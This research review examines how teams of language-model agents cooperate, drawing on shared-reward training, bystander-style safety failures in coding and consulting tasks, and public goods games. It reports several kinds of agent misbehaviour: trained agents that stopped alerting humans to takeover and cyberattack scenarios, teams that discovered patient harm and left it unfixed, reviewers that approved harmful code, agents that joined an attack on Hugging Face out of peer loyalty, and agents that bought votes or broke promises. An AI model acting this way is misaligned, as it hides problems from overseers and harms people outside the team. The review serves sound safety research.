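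3. The attempt ends when the task is finished or time runs out. The training program then adds up the rewards that all the agents' actions earned.
4. The program compares the totals from 16 attempts at the same task. An attempt above the average gets a positive score, called its advantage, and an attempt below it gets a negative one.
5. The program applies that one advantage to every token (a word or part of a word) that any agent wrote during the attempt. A positive advantage makes all of this text more likely in similar situations, whether or not it helped.

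The time limit rose from 2 hours to just over 5 hours during training. Having a limit gave agents a reason to work in parallel, since a team that got more done before the deadline earned a higher reward. The lead worked alone in about a fifth of the attempts. In the rest, the reward included a penalty for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allowed.

After 200 training steps, the average score on 16 tests not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. This shows that a team of up to nine can improve without individual credit, but it took a lot of data, with each step using between 200 and 900 groups of 16 attempts. Zarov and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method alone would work for teams of hundreds, which fits the calculation above.

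Sharing one set of weights may have helped, because any update to one agent also changes its teammates, so no agent can become lazy on its own. But the model can still learn to be lazy in one role, as happened in the pair of agents that Zhang and colleagues studied, which also shared weights.

### Help and review within the team

Specialists planned or offered to help a teammate more often as training went on. Among teams with at least two specialists, the share of attempts in which this happened rose from about 10% towards 60%. Attempts also became longer, from an average of 1.3 hours to 2.5, which gave agents more time to make an offer. At the original hourly rate of offers, the extra time would have raised the share only to about 18%.

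The figures on reviews are less clear. The share of teams in which at least one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%, but by the same calculation the extra time alone would have raised it to about 63%. The amount of text that agents wrote and read for reviews is better evidence. It rose from about 900 to 2,900 tokens per hour.

The teams also changed how they divided the work. In software projects built from scratch, the share of plans that split the program into components fell from 71% to 36%. The share in which one agent builds the program while others test and review it rose from 22% to 49%. The sepsis team had a plan of the first type, which, unlike the second, gave nobody the job of testing the assembled system.

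However, training encourages such reviews only if they tend to raise the team's score. A reviewer learns to find bugs that lower the score, so it may not learn to find faults that harm people outside the team. Helping a teammate also involves no sacrifice when both agents receive the same reward. The researchers had to test the agents in situations unlike their training to find out whether they had become more cooperative in general.

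### Cooperation in games outside training

Zarov and colleagues ran several games with ten checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved between steps 50 and 200 of training. In the public goods game without punishment, contributions averaged 49% of the endowment at step 50, rose to 81% at step 100 and fell to 31% at step 150. They then rose again to 50–53% at steps 186 to 200.

Training therefore seems to raise or lower contributions depending on which checkpoints are compared. Contributions did not clearly change between step 50 and step 200. Agents gave generously at first at every checkpoint, but their contributions fell more during a game at later checkpoints. Nobody contributed in the final round of 23% of games at step 100, compared with 71% from step 150 onwards. When the agents could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% at every checkpoint. The report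 does not give the multiplication factor m, so the results are hard to compare with those from other public goods games.

Cooperation also fell in a stag hunt with eight agents. In each of three rounds, an agent chose hare, which paid 4 tokens for certain, or stag, which paid more but only if at least six agents chose it. The share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56% over training. Free riding cannot explain this, because agents that chose hare received nothing from a successful stag hunt.

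The agents' reasoning suggests that they became less willing to rely on one another. The share of agents that mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% to at least 96%, while openly self-interested language did not increase. Such caution can become justified, because agents that avoid stag make it riskier for the others to choose it. An agent that chooses stag is almost certain to succeed if each of the other seven has a 98% chance of doing the same, but it succeeds only about a third of the time if that chance is 56%.

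However, the agents' choices were not independent. If they had been, at least six of the eight agents would have chosen stag in only 24% of rounds, given the final rate of stag choices. The groups succeeded in 49% of rounds, which suggests that some groups kept cooperating while others gave up.

In another game, agents could keep their tokens, give them to their own team, spend them against a rival team or put them in a pool that benefited all eight agents. The share of tokens spent against rivals fell from 56% at step 50 to about 2% at steps 150 to 165, then rose to between 10% and 12%. But agents never put more than 1% into the common pool. They kept much of what they no longer spent against rivals and gave the rest to their own team.

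A fourth game resembled the volunteer's dilemma, except that two of eight crew members had to give up their places so that the other six would have enough air. Enough agents volunteered in all 270 games up to step 190, but at step 200 the group failed in 2 of 30 games. The agents drew lots, but most of those chosen declined, and nobody else volunteered instead. Because the draw wasn't binding, each agent could wait for the group to decide.

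Training on a shared reward therefore did not make the agents generally willing to cooperate. This is not very surprising, because they had always been rewarded for the team's result and had no practice in giving up a private reward or in trusting others who might keep theirs.

Joint training has had clearer benefits outside its training tasks when cooperation means sharing information. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models to choose the best option from a table of ratings when each agent saw only part of the table. They rewarded an agent for telling its teammates something that made the correct option look more likely. If a message raised the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for two teammates, the agent earned one bit for each, or two in total. It earned nothing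 for repeating something everybody already knew.

After training, all three models improved on each of seven unfamiliar collaboration tasks. Versions that Chen and colleagues trained only on the team's final result had lower combined scores. Credit for individual messages seems to help small models, even though the much larger Avalon-M1 improved without it. But an agent gives up very little by sending a useful message, so the improvement doesn't show that these models would contribute more in a public goods game.

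### Refusing to cause harm and reporting it

Zarov and colleagues also tested the model in three safety scenarios, running each one 30 times at every checkpoint. In the takeover scenario, eight agents could take control from a human committee. In the whistleblowing scenario, engineers were asked to sign a falsified safety report. In the cyberattack scenario, other agents set up by the researchers pressed the agents to join an attack on an outside computer service.

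The agents almost always refused to do harm, but in two scenarios they largely stopped telling humans about the problem.

| Scenario | Refusal | Reporting at step 50 | Reporting at later checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Every agent | Every run | At most 7% of runs from step 100 |
| Whistleblowing | At least 99% of engineers | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190, 53% at step 200 |
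| Cyberattack | Every run | 77% of runs | 20% of runs at step 100, 0–3% from step 150 |

The agents usually still recognised the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluations team in 97% to 100% of runs up to step 180, although this fell to 70% at step 200. The agents kept out of the attack but didn't alert the people who could have stopped it, a pattern Zarov and colleagues call insularity.

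A shared reward gives every agent an incentive to benefit the team, but a report to a human overseer, like a good test in the sepsis task, mainly benefits people outside the team. If a report adds nothing to the team's score, the agents may not make one even if none of them is free riding.

Diffusion of responsibility, which Srinivasan and colleagues found in teams that had not been trained together, may contribute to the decline. But it explains the decline poorly, because the takeover team also had eight agents at step 50, when every run produced a report. In the volunteer's dilemma, all eight agents would stay silent 93% of the time only if an agent that reported lost about 94% of the benefit it got from the report.

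### Why reporting may have declined

Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but say their experiments do not isolate the cause. The lack of a reward would have to work indirectly, because training neither encourages nor discourages reporting to an outsider if agents have no occasion to do it. Agents may instead have learned to take every problem to their teammates, which often helped the team. For example, one agent at step 170 explained on the team's message board why it would not join the cyberattack.

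Missing rewards do not easily explain two results. Reporting in the whistleblowing scenario returned to its original level by step 190, although the researchers describe no new reward for it. This was the only scenario in which the decline reversed. Refusals to cause harm also remained almost universal while reporting declined, although the researchers describe no reward for refusing either.

Other parts of the training changed at the same time. The time limit rose, the researchers added new tasks, and the program changed how often it used each type of task. The model may also have lost some habits it had learned before the team training. Any of these could have affected reporting independently of the shared reward.

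The most important missing comparison is a model trained alone on the same tasks with the same amount of computing. If that model also stopped reporting, the shared reward would probably not be the cause. The researchers say they lacked the resources to run this experiment. The attempts in which the lead worked alone are no substitute, because the lead was also trained on all the team attempts.

Standard training can also change how much models cooperate. *Coopshift* compares versions of the same models from different stages of standard training, without training them as a team. It finds that later stages strengthen the "memory curse", in which models cooperate less when they see more of a game's history. Similarly, agents from the later Avalon-M1 checkpoints began public goods games generously and then stopped contributing, so it is unclear how much of the change in these games came from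 team training.

Thirty runs per checkpoint are enough to show a large decline within this one model. If none of the 30 runs produces a report, the true rate could be as high as about 11%, which is still far below 77%. In the cyberattack scenario, the agents that urged the attack ran on a different version of the model at the last three checkpoints, but reporting had almost disappeared before then.

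All the results come from one model trained once, so more runs of the same checkpoints would not show whether another team would develop in the same way. Reporting in the whistleblowing scenario rose by about 30 percentage points in the 20 steps before step 190, so a developer who stopped training slightly earlier or later could have released a team that behaved quite differently. Zarov and colleagues plan to reward outside reporting in future training. To test their explanation, they would also need to repeat the training without that reward and compare the results.

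## Teams of language models given a common safety goal

Avalon-M1's agents largely stopped reporting problems to humans while they trained on a shared reward. But a team can neglect safety even if its agents have never trained together and have no private reward to protect. Srinivasan and colleagues gave such teams an explicit safety goal and compared them with single agents running on the same models. In the sepsis task, the teams scored lower on safety than the single agents for all five models, though the difference was small for two.

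### One coder against a team of nine

The single agent was a coder that did the whole job. The team had a manager and eight coders, each with one module. The coders could change every file in the shared workspace but could not message each other. The manager could read the files but not edit them.

The agents had 400 patient records showing who had sepsis, which they could use to build the program that decides whom to treat. Srinivasan and colleagues then ran the finished program on 100 new records, 28 of them from patients with sepsis. The safety score is the percentage of those 28 patients that the program treats, and the goal was 95%, which requires treating at least 27 of them.

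Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient, which is above the $1,000 limit. A program that stays within the limit can treat at most 14 patients, so it would catch only half of the sepsis cases even with perfect predictions. Since no program can meet both goals, the researchers compared each team's score with the single agent's rather than with the 95% goal.

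The experiments covered five Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview), with about 30 runs for each combination of model and set-up. A second version of the single agent had two extra sentences in its instructions saying that it was responsible for the system's safety. A remedy counted as successful if it brought the team's results into the range between those of the two single-agent versions, with a margin for chance. This guards against a remedy that looks good only because its wording mentions safety.

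On this task, the team's safety score was lower than the single agent's. The gap was largest with the most capable model, Mythos Preview, at 59 percentage points. It was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

The Mythos Preview teams must have caught at most about 16% of the sepsis patients on average, because the best remedy raised their score by 84 points and no score can exceed 100. Treating 14 patients at random would catch 14%. A team that put the budget first should have done better than random selection, so the low scores look more like the result of a faulty program than of a decision to save money. By the same arithmetic, the single agent caught at most about 75%, so it missed the safety goal too.

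### Who tested the system and who fixed it

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts to find out what the agents did about harm. It recorded whether any agent in a run tested the assembled program on real patient records, whether any discovered that the program was failing to treat sick people, and how agents responded to that discovery. An agent could try to fix the fault, deflect it by saying that someone else should fix it, or rationalise it by arguing that it did not need fixing. Some agents did none of these and finished their work.

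Sonnet 4.6 had to support each of these judgements with a quotation. But it also had each program's score, which could have influenced its judgements even though it was instructed not to reason backwards from the score.

Teams running on Mythos Preview tested the assembled program less often than the single agent, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they did discover. A coder that checks only its own module cannot see that the whole program sends sick people home. Across the five models, at least one agent discovered harm in an average of 27% of team runs. That is low for a group of nine, since it implies only about a 3% chance per agent if all nine were equally likely to discover harm and did so independently.

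Srinivasan and colleagues see this as diffusion of responsibility. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms until one of the speakers seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who believed nobody else could hear it, 85% sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were. The other speakers were recordings, so the students were reacting only to what they believed about the group.

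Even if each person in a group is less likely to seek help, the victim may not be less likely to get it. If five people each seek help with a probability of 31%, the chance that at least one of them does is 84%, almost the same as when only one person is present. In the Mythos Preview teams, however, the chance that at least one of the nine agents tested the program was lower than for a single agent.

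### How much of the gap these behaviours explain

If teams score lower because they test and fix less, a team and a single agent that test and fix equally should get similar scores. Srinivasan and colleagues checked this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Using 1,054 runs of the sepsis task, they first fitted an equation to estimate how much higher each set-up scored than the ordinary team, allowing for differences between models. They then added to the equation, one at a time, whether any agent tested the program, whether any discovered harm and whether any tried to fix it. If a set-up's advantage shrinks after these additions, the behaviours account for that part of it.

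The table shows the results in percentage points. The last four rows are remedies that the researchers tried on the team.

| Set-up | Advantage over the ordinary team | Allowing for testing | Also for discovery | Also for fixing | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 18.4 | 16.8 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 10.4 | 9.9 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 19.7 | 18.2 | 6.4 | 76% |
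| Safety document | 15.2 | 15.3 | 15.4 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Document and lead | 31.8 | 25.5 | 24.2 | 12.0 | 62% |

The single agent's advantage falls from 24.1 points to 3.9, and the remaining 3.9 points could be due to chance. Most of the drop comes when the equation accounts for fixing. Testing may still matter more than this suggests, because agents cannot fix harm that nobody has discovered.

The equation also estimates how each behaviour relates to the score. Testing is associated with a score 9.6 points higher, discovering harm with a score 17.6 points lower, and trying to fix it with a score 35.8 points higher. Discovery is presumably linked to lower scores because harm is easier to find in a bad program, not because finding it makes the program worse. By these estimates, a run in which agents tested the program, found harm and left it alone would score about 8 points lower than a run in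 which nobody tested. If they also tried to fix the harm, the run would score about 28 points higher than one without testing.

The 84% figure needs some caution because the researchers randomly assigned the set-ups but not the behaviours. They can say that working in a team caused the lower scores, but agents that happened to be more cautious in a particular run might have both fixed more faults and written a safer program to begin with.

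The share explained also varies between models. It was 56% for Opus 4.7, 79% for Mythos Preview and 118% for Opus 4.6. A figure above 100% means that the team would do better than the single agent if it behaved the same way. Even when the equation includes the model, the set-up and all three behaviours, it accounts for only 36% of the variation in scores between runs.

### News recommendations and consulting proposals

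The second software task was to write a program that recommends 50 news articles out of 90. The goals were to keep misinformation to 5% of the list and to reach at least 5 million views. The most popular articles were mostly misinformation, and even the 50 most viewed totaled only 4.3 million views. A full list could not meet the safety goal either, because half of the 90 articles were misinformation, so any 50 would include at least 5 of them, or 10%.

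This time, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. Its teams scored 3 points lower on safety than the single agent, while teams running on the other four models scored 12 to 17 points lower. A developer who tested Mythos Preview teams only on this task would not have been warned about their performance on the sepsis task.

Diffusion of responsibility explains less of the gap here. An agent discovered harm in only about 7% of team runs, and in none of the runs with Mythos Preview. Testing, discovery and fixing accounted for 16% of the single agent's advantage, and that share could be due to chance.

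Teams may also have designed their programs differently from the start. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used earlier versions of the same tasks in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. With Opus 4.1, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while 37 of 50 teams relied on a language model without such safeguards. A program without a filter can recommend more misinformation even if the team tests it as often as a single agent would.

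In both studies, agents were also asked to write consulting proposals for ten scenarios, which Shen and colleagues based on cases where US authorities had acted against companies. In one, a regional bank wants to increase its profits, a goal that Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. With Opus 4.1, single agents' proposals scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams' proposals, on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them also judged the teams' proposals to be less ethical.

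Some agents in these consulting teams raised ethical concerns by email. Their colleagues ignored the emails and then left those agents off later ones. The bystander experiments are a poor model of this failure, because agents spoke up but could not change the proposal.

Srinivasan and colleagues confirmed the consulting gap for Opus 4.1. They also found some gaps for Opus 4.7 and smaller ones for the other models. They may have underestimated how cautious single agents were, because they could score only runs that produced a proposal. With Sonnet 4.6 and instructions that put business first, they had to exclude 124 of 150 single-agent runs, many of which may have been refusals.

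Newer models have not consistently closed the gap. In the earlier study, when Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the team's shortfall on the sepsis task fell from 15.4 points to 0.7 and the consulting gap nearly disappeared, but the gap on the news task stayed the same. In the later study, the newer Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all had large sepsis gaps. The teams also differed between the two studies, so the model may not be the only reason the results differ.

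### Remedies

Srinivasan and colleagues tried to close the gap by changing the team's instructions and communication. For the sepsis task, the table shows how many points higher each set-up scored on safety than the ordinary team. It includes the single agent for comparison.

| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Document and lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 54 | 54 | 79 | 84 |
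| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 16 | 16 | 23 | 29 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | −3 | 7 | 38 | 36 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 6 | 11 | −1 | 11 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 16 | 19 |

In the group chat, all nine agents could post messages and read each other's. The chat helped teams running on Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, but not teams running on Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6.

Reviews did not reliably help. In these set-ups, a coder could not finish its module until a reviewer had approved it. The researchers tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and reviews by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Shen and colleagues report that reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work. In one run of the news task, a coder proposed a method that maximised misinformation, and the reviewer approved it despite having developed a more balanced method itself.

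The safety document described what the whole system had to do to be safe. The manager wrote it before dividing up the work and gave it to every coder. It barely changed how often agents tested the program or discovered harm. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made coders more cautious within their own modules.

The safety lead was one of the eight coders. The manager made it responsible for making sure the finished system met the safety goal, and it could change any file to do so. On the sepsis task, the safety lead had a larger effect than the document with every model except Opus 4.1.

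The document and the lead were most reliable when combined. With both, the Mythos Preview team scored about 25 points above the single agent, but the Opus 4.7 team's average stayed about 7 points below the single agent's score. The gains came mostly at the expense of the budget, because treating more patients costs more.

Results were weaker on the news task. The document and the lead together raised the safety score by 8.5 points on average, less than the single agent's 12.4-point advantage. The lead alone added 1.5 points, less than the document (5.3) or the group chat (4.3). In the consulting task, an ethics lead with authority over the team was enough to raise Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent. Appointing a lead may help most when the harm is easy to see once someone looks for it, as in the sepsis task.

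### Telling everyone and telling one agent

In another set-up, the instructions made every coder personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Each coder was to test the system and fix any safety problem, whichever module it came from. This gave every coder the lead's authority to make changes but did not reliably close the gap.

The researchers also tried requiring coders to report any safety concern to the manager, who then decided what to do. This did not reliably help either, since a reporting rule has no effect if nobody runs the test that would reveal a concern.

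The mediation analysis did not include these two set-ups, so it cannot show why telling everyone had less effect than telling one agent. Each coder may have left the testing to the other seven, as in the volunteer's dilemma. A simpler possible explanation is that a coder that finishes early has no assembled program to test. In the software that ran these teams, an idle agent starts working again only when it receives a new task or message. A coder could therefore accept responsibility for the whole system, finish its module and never return to test the result.

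The lead was less likely to have this problem because its assigned job included checking the finished system. Sending every coder a message once the program is complete could separate the two explanations. If the coders still did not test it, they would more likely be relying on each other.

### Who could have prevented the harm

In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) define an agent as responsible for an outcome if it could have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. They say diffusion of responsibility occurs when two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome.

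Suppose nine agents can each report a fault in a release, and none does. If one report is enough to halt the release, each agent could have stopped it, so all nine are responsible. If halting it takes five reports, no agent could have stopped it alone, so nobody is responsible. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) call the first case diffusion of responsibility and the second a responsibility gap. A developer who requires more reports to avoid false alarms can therefore replace diffusion with a gap.

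Naumov and Tao prove that two agents can avoid diffusion of responsibility only if one of them can decide the outcome alone from the start. With more agents, avoiding it requires an "elected dictatorship", a procedure that always gives one agent full control of the decision at some point. The proof covers procedures in which agents act in turn and know what the others have already done, so it does not apply to procedures such as a secret ballot.

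This result seems to offer only limited support for appointing a safety lead. In the study by Srinivasan and colleagues, appointing a lead changed what the agents did, but the other coders could still edit the files, so more than one agent could still have prevented the harm. The researchers also point out that the formal definition is about who could be blamed, while their study is about whether agents act.

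### Team size, roles and the single agent as a yardstick

The bystander experiment changed only the supposed number of listeners. Replacing one coder with a team of nine changed much more than the number of agents. Each coder on the team had a narrow task and could not message the others, and parts written by different coders had to fit together. The comparison therefore cannot show how much the number of agents matters.

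Shen and colleagues generated 90 consulting organisations with 3 to 16 agents and different structures, roles and connections. These differences had little effect on the gap. This suggests that dividing up the work matters more than the number of agents, at least for consulting. A more direct test would give one agent the eight software modules in sequence, with the same instructions as the coders. If it also failed to test the assembled program, other agents would not be needed to explain the failure.

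The single agent is also a debatable standard of comparison. Srinivasan and colleagues use it because it shows how a fully informed and well-trained agent balances the two goals. But with Mythos Preview, the single agent still left at least a quarter of the sepsis patients untreated, and some hospitals might want a different balance between safety and cost. A team's lower score therefore shows only that it behaved differently from the single agent, while the evidence that it neglected safety comes from the transcripts.

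Anthropic developed all five models and the model that read the transcripts. Two of the four researchers work there, and an Anthropic fellowship programme supported the study. All four researchers also worked on the earlier study, so the two studies are not independent.

Shen and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, and found no consistent gap. But GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails correctly, so these results do not show that teams using other developers' models avoid the problem.

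*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from 18 models by several developers. In 30 of its tasks, the team needs something that is nobody's job, such as help for a struggling colleague, and nobody asks the model to act. The researchers scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone. GPT-6 Astra successfully took the initiative in 87% of tests, Gemini 4 Argon in 73%, Claude Opus 5.5 in 72% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 54%. Two smaller models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, did so in only 8% and 5%.

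Models from more than one developer therefore neglect unassigned work. The most capable models generally did better on these tasks, but not on the sepsis task. This may be because a colleague's difficulties appear in the conversation, whereas a coder on the sepsis team had to look for the fault.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether models report misconduct when a teammate falsifies or hides a result and asks them to go along. The flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all scored 100%. But outside such tests, in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents realised this was unethical and outside their task, but joined partly because they were inclined to help their peers. Its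 main findings include no case of an agent alerting a human, though some may have done so.

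## Punishment, matching and agreements that raise contributions

The remedies for the sepsis team changed instructions and roles but not rewards. If the rewards favour free riding, an appointed tester loses by doing its job. In the linear game, an agent gains 1 − m for every unit it withholds. This gain is 0.6 in the four-player game and 0.8 in the team of nine coders. Punishment, matching and binding agreements can each cancel it.

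### The fine that cancels the gain from free riding

Suppose an agent loses f for every unit it withholds. Contributing a unit instead of keeping it then changes its payoff by

m − 1 + f

so contributing pays when f is above 1 − m. In the four-player game, an agent that keeps all 10 units has to lose more than 6.

A fine just above this level is enough for an agent that calculates its best choice, but not for a learner that chooses partly at random. A fine of f replaces m with m + f in the resting-point formula. At m = 0.2 and T = 0.5, a fine of 0.8 raises the contribution rate only to 50%, while a fine of 1.6 raises it to 83%.

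*LMFPPO-UBP* (2026) adds a fine for free riders to a public goods game that reinforcement learning agents play on a grid. Contributors pay nothing to impose the fine, which rises with the number of the free rider's neighbours that contribute. The fine is therefore weakest where contributions are lowest, and a free rider surrounded by other free riders loses nothing.

### Who pays for punishing

If the agents have to do the punishing themselves, those that punish lose some of their own payoff. In the model in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026), a punisher contributes to the pot and also gives up some payoff to impose a larger fine on each free rider in its group. A player that contributes but never punishes avoids this loss and still benefits if the fines work. Researchers call this the second-order free-rider problem.

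For example, suppose one agent in the four-player game keeps its 10 units, and each unit spent on punishment takes 3 from the target. A fine of 6 costs the punisher 2. If the fine makes the free rider contribute 10 in the next round, each of the other three gains 4, whichever of them punished. The three face a volunteer's dilemma with a benefit of 4 and a cost of 2. In the equilibrium where all three behave alike, each punishes 29% of the time, and nobody punishes 35% of the time.

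In the team of nine, imposing a fine of 8 costs the punisher about 2.7, but one round of full contributions from the free rider is worth only 2 to each colleague. The punisher therefore gains only if the effect lasts at least two rounds.

People often punish each other, and their contributions rise. In the human data that Teo used, the option to punish raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. With the Qwen 2.5 models, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. Agents that contributed more also received more punishment, although fines should fall on those that contribute less. Teo cautions that a program had to convert the models' written replies into numbers, which may have introduced errors.

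The Avalon-M1 agents, by contrast, contributed almost everything when they could punish each other. Because models differ in this way, a developer cannot assume that agents will punish free riders just because they can.

### Managers who can fine

If only one agent has the power to punish, no agent can wait for another to do it. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* with groups of five language-model agents. Each agent received 20 tokens per round for 20 rounds, with r = 1.6 and so m = 0.32. One agent, the manager, saw every contribution and could spend its own earnings on punishment and rewards, up to 10 tokens on each. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target, and each token spent on rewards gave the target 3.

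A worker that keeps all 20 tokens gains 13.6, which the manager can cancel by spending about 4.5. If the worker then contributes everything in the next round, the manager gets back 6.4. The manager can therefore gain more from punishing than it spends, although the budget is only enough to punish two full free riders per round. Nobody can fine a manager that free rides, so the workers can only vote it out.

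In one reported comparison, Grok 3 contributed in 16% of cases without a manager and in all cases with one, while Qwen Plus rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%. But only the groups with managers could send messages. In another experiment without managers, messages alone raised Grok's rate to 95% and Qwen's to 62%. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from communication.

Comparing mixed groups is fairer because all of them could send messages. With an elected manager, groups of five different models contributed in 99% to 100% of cases. Without one, the rate was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in every group that included Qwen, but only 0.5 points lower in the group that did not. In groups with no manager that included both Grok and Qwen, those two agents' contributions fell towards zero by the last round.

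These rates count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so they can hide large differences in how much agents give. Claude Sonnet 4.5 workers counted as fully cooperative under every manager, but they gave 10 tokens under a Qwen manager and almost 20 under a Claude or Grok manager.

Seyedin and colleagues also varied who could see the punishment. It was visible to everyone, visible only to its target, or anonymous. In the anonymous case, the target saw that it had lost tokens but not why. The table shows how often agents broke a promise about how much they would contribute.

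| Model | Visible to all | Visible to the target | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | not reported | 2.4% |
| Grok 3 | 0% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2% | 11.3% | 7.3% |
| Qwen Plus | 21.4% | not reported | 21.7% |

The researchers conclude that visible punishment keeps most models honest. The evidence is weak because most of the differences are small, each set-up had at most five trials, and the study gives no margins of error. Two experiments with the same set-up, without managers or messages, also gave very different rates for Gemini (96% and 55.5%).

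Elections did little to hold managers to account. Groups running on one model never replaced their first elected manager, and mixed groups did so in only 4 of 48 elections. Votes against the manager were usually split among several candidates. Claude and Qwen offered private deals, such as rewards in exchange for votes, even when the job had no salary. Three more models began offering them when the job came with a salary of 5 tokens per round, which the manager received whether or not it punished free riders. GPT-4o was the only model that never offered such deals.

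### Voting on a rule to enforce

Agents can also decide by vote what counts as free riding. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied groups that share a fish stock, where cooperating means not taking too much. Agents could give up some of their own earnings to punish others, learn from those who earned more, and vote on a common rule for how much to take.

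In groups of ten simple programmed agents, cooperation declined faster after the researchers switched off punishment in round 15. They did not repeat this test with language models. Groups of language models lasted an average of 16.2 rounds out of a possible 50 without voting or learning from others, 17.6 with only learning from others and 27.1 with only voting.

Groups of agents that started with selfish beliefs lasted 38.2 rounds when they could only vote, sometimes longer than groups that could also learn from others. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents may copy others that overfish and do well in the short term. This fits the evidence that showing agents each other's payoffs can encourage free riding.

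Voting did not help every model equally. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted only 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other models. Unlike a fishing rule, which only requires agents to hold back, a rule about safety testing would require them to do extra work.

### Agents that always contribute and agents that copy

Instead of punishing free riders, a developer can add agents whose own contributions change the incentives. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, simulated a population of 1,024 players who play in groups of five. Players who earn more leave more offspring. AI agents replace a share ρ of each player's k = 4 partners and follow one of three policies:

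- **Always contribute.** The agents contribute whatever the player does.
- **Player control.** Each player has an evolving setting that determines how often the agents around it contribute.
- **Mimicry.** The agents contribute with the same probability as the player.

Agents that always contribute raise a player's payoff by the same amount whether or not the player contributes. The player's own contribution still changes its payoff by m − 1, so these agents don't change which choice gives the higher payoff. In the simulations, they raised total contributions, but the players themselves still began contributing only at about the same r as before.

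Letting players control their agents does not stop the players themselves from free riding either. Players evolved to make their agents contribute, because each contributing agent gives the player m and the player gives up nothing. But the player's own contribution still changed its payoff by m − 1, and players continued to free ride at the same values of r.

Under mimicry, a player that contributes brings an average of ρk agents with it. Its decision adds 1 + ρk units to the pot instead of 1, so contributing pays when

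m × (1 + ρk) > 1

Since m = r/(k + 1), the threshold for r is (k + 1)/(1 + ρk), and the simulations closely matched it.

| Share of partners that copy the player | Threshold for r | Threshold for m |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 1 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.2 |

Agents that always contribute can still influence partners that respond to what others do. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, such agents helped sustain contributions among language models, which could read the record of earlier rounds. Hintze and Adami's players had no such record, so their result is about incentives and does not rule out this kind of influence.

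Mimicry also has limits. The agents copy free riding as readily as contributing, and the model assumes they observe the player perfectly. They copy only one player at a time. Suppose six of nine agents copy a single player and m = 0.2. A unit from that player adds 7 units to the pot and returns 1.4 to the player. If the six agents instead match the average of three players, a unit from one of those players adds only 3 units and returns 0.6, so the player again does better by free riding.

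### Commitments to match the average

Agents can solve this problem if they all make binding promises to respond to one another. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026) analyse such promises mathematically in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*. Each player commits to a reaction function, a rule that sets its contribution for every possible combination of the others' contributions. A smart contract holds the players' deposits and carries out the rules. It is a program on a shared digital ledger, and nobody can change it after it starts.

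The contract searches for a fixed point, a set of contributions that satisfies every player's rule. For the public goods game, Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend matching the average of the others' contributions, rounded down to a whole number. If all four players in the running example adopt this rule, everyone contributing 10 is a fixed point, because the average of the others' contributions is 10 for each player.

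Suppose one player commits to contributing nothing. If the other three start at 10, each sees the others contribute an average of 6.67 and drops to 6. They then see an average of 4 and drop to 4, then to 2, 1 and 0. The free rider ends up with 10 instead of the 16 it would have received by matching the other players.

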